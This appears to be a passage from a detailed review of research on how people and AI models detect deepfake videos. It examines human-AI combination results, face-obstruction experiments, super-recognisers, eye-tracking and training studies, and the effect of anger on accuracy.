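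Results like those for Experiment 2's individual participants are common outside deepfake detection. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each difference as Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. Combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (g = −0.23).

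People and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who gave people the same kind of advice on different tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. When classifying birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

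The results for Experiment 2's DFDC videos resemble those for the hotel reviews. Individuals were less accurate than the model, and its advice raised their accuracy, but not to the model's level. People were better than the model on the two leader deepfakes, but unlike in the bird task, its advice made them worse. Two videos can't overturn a pattern from 106 experiments, but they show that people who are better at a task do not always know when to ignore a model's confident predictions.

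Groh and colleagues suggest that more explainable software would help people decide when to trust it. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations or from displaying the AI's confidence. Their later analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers 420 papers on generative AI and uses AI agents to find and code the studies. In an exploratory comparison, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone. As in the earlier analysis, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35).

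The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. In deepfake detection, the recruited crowd could decide only the seven videos that the model scored 0.50, meaning it had no verdict, and the model could decide the other 43. Together they would get 46 of the 50 right. They would still miss both leader deepfakes, because the model confidently classified them as real and so they would not go to the crowd.

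## Randomized tests of face processing and anger

Groh and colleagues also wanted to know how untrained people spot deepfakes. They suspected that holistic face processing, or perceiving a face as a whole and not part by part, helps people do this, and they expected anger to make people worse at it. To test both ideas, they randomly changed how some videos looked and what some participants wrote about beforehand.

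Most evidence for holistic processing comes from disrupting it. Turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces more than of most other objects. Joining the top half of one person's face to the bottom half of another's makes both halves hard to identify, because they seem to fuse into a new face. Sliding the halves apart makes them easier to identify.

### Three ways to obstruct a face

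In Experiment 2, one sixth of the videos appeared upside down, one sixth with the top and bottom halves of the face misaligned, and one sixth with the eyes covered. The website assigned these changes at random, so different people saw the same video in different forms.

The researchers estimated the effect of each obstruction with a linear regression on the accuracy score, which reflects both the participant's verdict and their stated confidence. The regression gives every video its own baseline, so an obstruction cannot look harmful just because it fell on harder videos. It also accounts for similarity among answers from the same person. Recruited participants averaged 65.5% without obstructions, and the table shows the changes from the baselines in percentage points.

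| Obstruction | Recruited, all videos | Recruited, real videos | Recruited, fakes | Non-recruited, all videos | Winning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upside down | −4.3 | −9.1 | +1.0 | −5.3 | −12.1 |
| Misaligned | −6.1 | −4.2 | −7.7 | −7.0 | +1.1 |
| Eyes covered | −4.4 | −2.3 | −6.3 | −4.0 | −0.3 |

All three obstructions significantly lowered recruited participants' overall scores. (The drop for misalignment is 6.3 points in the paper's text but 6.1 in its table.) Inversion significantly affected scores only on real videos, and the other two obstructions only on fakes.

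The non-recruited group provides a larger check, with about 54,000 answers. All three obstructions lowered its scores on both real and fake videos, and inversion again lowered them more on real videos (8.0 points) than on fakes (2.7). At least one obstruction significantly lowered accuracy on 29 of the 50 videos. Misalignment had the largest average effect but significantly lowered accuracy on only 14 videos, compared with 22 for each of the others, so its effect was probably concentrated in fewer videos.

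Experiment 1 tested only inversion. Visitors saw an upside-down pair of videos on either their fourth or fifth trial and another on their ninth. They were 5.6 percentage points less accurate on these pairs.

Inversion lowered the winning model's score by 12.1 points, a larger drop than people's, although 50 videos are too few to be sure of the difference. The other two obstructions had no detectable effect on the model, but the 95% intervals run from a loss of roughly 8 points to a gain of roughly 8, so losses as large as people's are still possible. The model's results fit its training, which included partly blanked-out faces but apparently no upside-down ones.

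### Sensitivity and bias

An accuracy score can fall because sensitivity drops, because people are less confident, or because their response bias changes. Inversion, for example, lowered recruited participants' confidence by two points. The paper's supplement lists the number of "fake" and "real" verdicts, excluding 50-50 answers, so sensitivity (d′) can be calculated separately from bias. The percentages below are for recruited participants.

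| Videos | Fakes caught | Real videos flagged | d′, recruited | d′, non-recruited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unobstructed | 60% | 25% | 0.92 | 1.22 |
| Upside down | 60% | 36% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| Misaligned | 50% | 30% | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Eyes covered | 54% | 28% | 0.70 | 0.97 |

Sensitivity fell under every obstruction in both groups, so a change in bias cannot be the whole explanation. The inversion effect in Experiment 1 also supports this conclusion, because bias of this kind cannot lower accuracy in the side-by-side task.

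The counts for recruited participants cover 5,634 answers, while the regression covers 4,236. The difference is about what one would expect if the counts include the 75 recruited participants who missed the attention check. The researchers report that including such participants does not qualitatively change their results.

The d′ figures also explain why inversion seemed to leave recruited participants' accuracy on fakes intact. Inversion made them less able to tell fake videos from real ones, but also more willing to answer "fake". These changes cancelled out on fakes, but both reduced accuracy on real videos. If participants' willingness to answer "fake" had stayed the same, a d′ of 0.62 would have meant catching about 54% of the fakes and flagging 30% of the real videos, instead of 60% and 36%.

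### The argument for holistic processing

Groh and colleagues conclude that specialised face processing helps people spot deepfakes. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People normally process faces holistically.
2. Turning a face upside down, splitting it or covering the eyes disrupts this processing.
3. People became worse at spotting deepfakes under all three obstructions.
4. The obstructed videos still contained evidence of manipulation, because the model did about as well on split and partly covered faces as on ordinary ones.
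5. Holistic processing therefore helps people spot deepfakes.

There is strong independent evidence that people process faces holistically, and the experiments clearly show that the obstructions lowered performance. It is less certain that they did so by disrupting holistic processing.

Covering the eyes removes a part of the picture that people rely on. Holmes, Somoray and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting fakes*, tracked the eye movements of 32 people judging DFDC videos and found that they fixated on the eyes 10.6 times per video, compared with 5.8 times for the mouth and 1.6 for the body. Even someone who inspected a face one feature at a time would do worse with the eyes hidden. Splitting the face removes less, but it adds an artificial edge and breaks up any traces of manipulation that cross it.

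The researchers' best reply to this objection is that the model could still detect the fakes, so the obstructions had not destroyed the evidence. But the model may use fine details that people never notice, and the obstructions could have removed only the evidence that people use. The researchers themselves suggest that the model's robustness may be a sign that it had fitted its training data too closely.

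Inversion removes no information from a video. However, it worsened the performance of the model too, which had learned from upright or nearly upright faces and has no human face perception to disrupt. People also have far more practice with upright faces. Holistic processing may result from that practice (the researchers leave this open), but practice could equally make people better at inspecting separate eyes and mouths in upright faces.

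Surprise at the strange displays is a less convincing explanation for the effects. They were similar in size for recruited participants, who had seen examples of all three obstructions before starting, and non-recruited participants, who had not.

The study's most important omission is a comparison with something other than faces. If inversion made it harder to spot a manipulated face but not a manipulated hand or car, that would point to specialised face processing. Without such a comparison, the study can't rule out that people are simply worse at judging any video turned upside down or cut in half.

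The Vladimir Putin deepfake, which altered only the mouth, shows how hard the explanations are to separate. Covering the eyes left the altered mouth visible but still lowered accuracy by 10.3 points, and misalignment lowered it by 20.7. People may have been comparing the mouth with the rest of the face, as the holistic account predicts. But both obstructions also make Putin harder to recognise, and viewers who don't recognise him can't consider whether he would say such things in English.

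The paper's abstract reasonably describes the results as "suggesting a role for specialized cognitive capacities". The unqualified statement near the end of the paper that specialised processing helps people is too strong, because the experiments had no non-face control.

### Super-recognisers

Super-recognisers, people with an exceptional ability to remember and match faces, should be especially good at spotting deepfakes if both tasks rely on the same skill. Some police forces look for super-recognisers among their officers. In *Deepfake Detection in Super-Recognizers and Police Officers*, Ramon, Vowels and Groh (2024) tested super-recognisers and Berlin police officers on the videos from the 2022 study, and compared the super-recognisers with other officers and the original participants.

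The 106 super-recognisers who judged pairs of videos were not significantly more accurate than the comparison group. The 68 who judged single videos did slightly better (p = 0.046), but the researchers had set a significance threshold of 0.001 because they made many comparisons. Among the police officers, scores on a demanding face-identity test had almost no correlation with accuracy on single videos (−0.03) and a weak, non-significant correlation with accuracy on pairs (0.12).

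Ramon and colleagues acknowledge that they would need further tests to show there is no effect. Still, their results for pairs make a large advantage unlikely. If an ordinary viewer is right on 80% of pairs, the 95% interval for a super-recogniser runs from about 79% to 84%. The new participants could also watch more videos than most of the original participants, which gave them more chance to learn.

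This is evidence against a simple version of the holistic account, in which better face recognition means better deepfake detection. Holistic processing could still play a role, because recognising a face is a different task from noticing that something is wrong with it. Ramon and colleagues also suggest that movement in the videos may have helped everyone and so hidden an advantage that super-recognisers have with still images. They incorrectly describe the 2022 study as finding that inversion worsened people's performance but not the model's. Inversion was the only obstruction that clearly worsened the model's performance.

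Super-recognisers are slightly better than other people at spotting still images of faces that software has generated from scratch. *Why most people fail to spot AI-generated faces* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by James Dunn and colleagues in which 36 super-recognisers classified 57.3% of faces correctly, compared with 50.7% for 89 other people. The generated faces were more average than real ones, and super-recognisers tended to classify the most average faces as artificial. But some of the most accurate participants were not super-recognisers.

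### Eye movements and brain activity

Eye-tracking has so far revealed little about how people decide whether a video is real. Holmes and colleagues found no difference in gaze between real videos and deepfakes, or between right and wrong answers. Accuracy was also unrelated to the share of time people spent looking at the eyes or mouth. But someone looking at the eyes can take in the whole face at once, so these results fit either holistic or part-by-part processing.

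The same researchers ran an online experiment with 391 people, some of whom first read a list of things to check from the MIT Media Lab's Detect Fakes project. The list changed what people reported doing. The share of participants who made general remarks about skin rose from 1% to 16%, while the share who mentioned a gut feeling fell from 10% to less than 1%. Accuracy was 60% with the list and 61% without it. People who switched to checking separate features did no worse, so the result doesn't show that this is the wrong approach, as a supporter of the holistic account might argue.

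In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake—And Neither Can Your Brain Nor Eyes*, Arisoy, Huq and colleagues (2026) recorded eye movements and electrical brain activity while people watched silent celebrity videos. Neither measure differed significantly between real videos and deepfakes. But the viewers were about 80% accurate, so the title is misleading. They evidently noticed differences that the recordings didn't capture, so the recordings can't show how they told the videos apart.

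A review, *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated Content*, also found no consistent gaze pattern that distinguishes AI-generated material. In FakeET, one deepfake-video study it covers, viewers focused more on the manipulated parts of the face, unlike the viewers in the study by Holmes and colleagues.

### Training people to judge whole faces

Training with still images has been more successful. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to pay attention to their overall impression of a face instead of looking for particular flaws. According to the Australian National University's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), the training covered distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. All 45 improved on faces they had not seen in training, and their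 average accuracy nearly doubled. A separate control study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation, and an online replication in Canada found similar gains.

Dawel and colleagues write that training people to look for specific flaws has been largely ineffective, but it has worked in at least one case. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, a short session that pointed out flaws and gave feedback helped super-recognisers and other people about equally. According to the University of Leeds' *Learning to spot AI generated faces*, trained super-recognisers were 64% accurate. Without training, super-recognisers identified 41% of the fake faces and other people identified 31%.

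These gains may not carry over to deepfake videos. The impression-based training works because generated faces tend to be more symmetrical and better proportioned than real ones, and the researchers have so far demonstrated it only on faces from StyleGAN, one family of image generators. A face swap puts one real person's features on another, so the result need not look unusually regular, and its flaws may appear only when the face moves. Deliberately judging a face's symmetry also differs from what psychologists call holistic processing, which is automatic.

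### Anger

Groh and colleagues studied incidental anger, which is anger unrelated to the video. In Experiment 1, they used pop-up messages between trials to ask some visitors to think about a time they had been really angry, happy or anxious. The messages did not significantly change visitors' reported emotions, so their lack of effect on accuracy is not evidence about the effect of emotion. The researchers also delayed the page by 0.6 seconds for some visitors to give them time to reflect, but this made no detectable difference.

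For Experiment 2, the researchers adapted an established writing exercise. Some recruited participants listed three to five things that made them angry and then described the worst in enough detail that a reader might get angry too. The others wrote about their day and how they usually spent their evenings. The paper reports no check on whether the exercise made people angry.

Overall, the angry group's accuracy score was 2.0 points lower, which is not a significant difference. The paper's text gives p = 0.280, but the estimate and standard error in its table imply about 0.15. In a preregistered follow-up, the group scored 5.2 points lower on real videos (p = 0.032) and 1.2 points higher on fakes, which was not significant. The result for real videos would also not be significant after a correction for testing real and fake videos separately, which would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.025.

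The researchers describe the 5.2 points as 24% of the largest possible effect, reasoning that accuracy on real videos could fall only from 71.6% to the chance level of 50%. But it can fall below 50% on real videos alone, because a participant who confidently called every video fake would score zero on them.

The verdict counts suggest that anger mainly made people more suspicious. The angry group judged 32% of real videos to be fake, compared with 25% for the control group, and identified almost the same share of fakes (58% against 57%). Its d′ was lower, at 0.68 against 0.84. That difference is uncertain because each person did only one writing exercise, so their many answers are not independent tests of its effect.

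Groh and colleagues suggest that angry people rely more on intuition and so may assume they have missed a manipulation when they can't see one. The researchers compare this with earlier work by Martel, Pennycook and Rand on news headlines. Emotion made people in that work more inclined to believe false headlines, but in the deepfake study it seems to have made them more inclined to doubt real videos.

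The researchers became more cautious about anger as they revised the paper. The title of the first preprint, *Comparing Human and Machine Deepfake Detection with Affective and Holistic Processing* (Groh, 2021), referred to emotion, and the researchers wrote in its abstract that "incidental anger decreases participants' performance". The final title and abstract don't mention anger. In the final paper, the researchers still see some evidence for their hypothesis but draw no firm conclusions, because the two experiments gave different results and the significant result was close to the significance threshold.

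Later evidence on mood gives the anger hypothesis little support. In a video experiment by Pehlivanoglu and colleagues, students' negative mood did not predict how well they detected deepfakes. Students in a less positive mood did slightly better, but this accounted for only about half a percent of the variation between people. The students reported their mood after judging the videos, so the difficulty of the task could have affected how they felt. Students who scored higher on a test of analytical thinking were also slightly better at detecting deepfake videos, which fits the idea that relying on intuition does some harm. In a separate experiment with still images, neither mood nor analytical thinking predicted performance.
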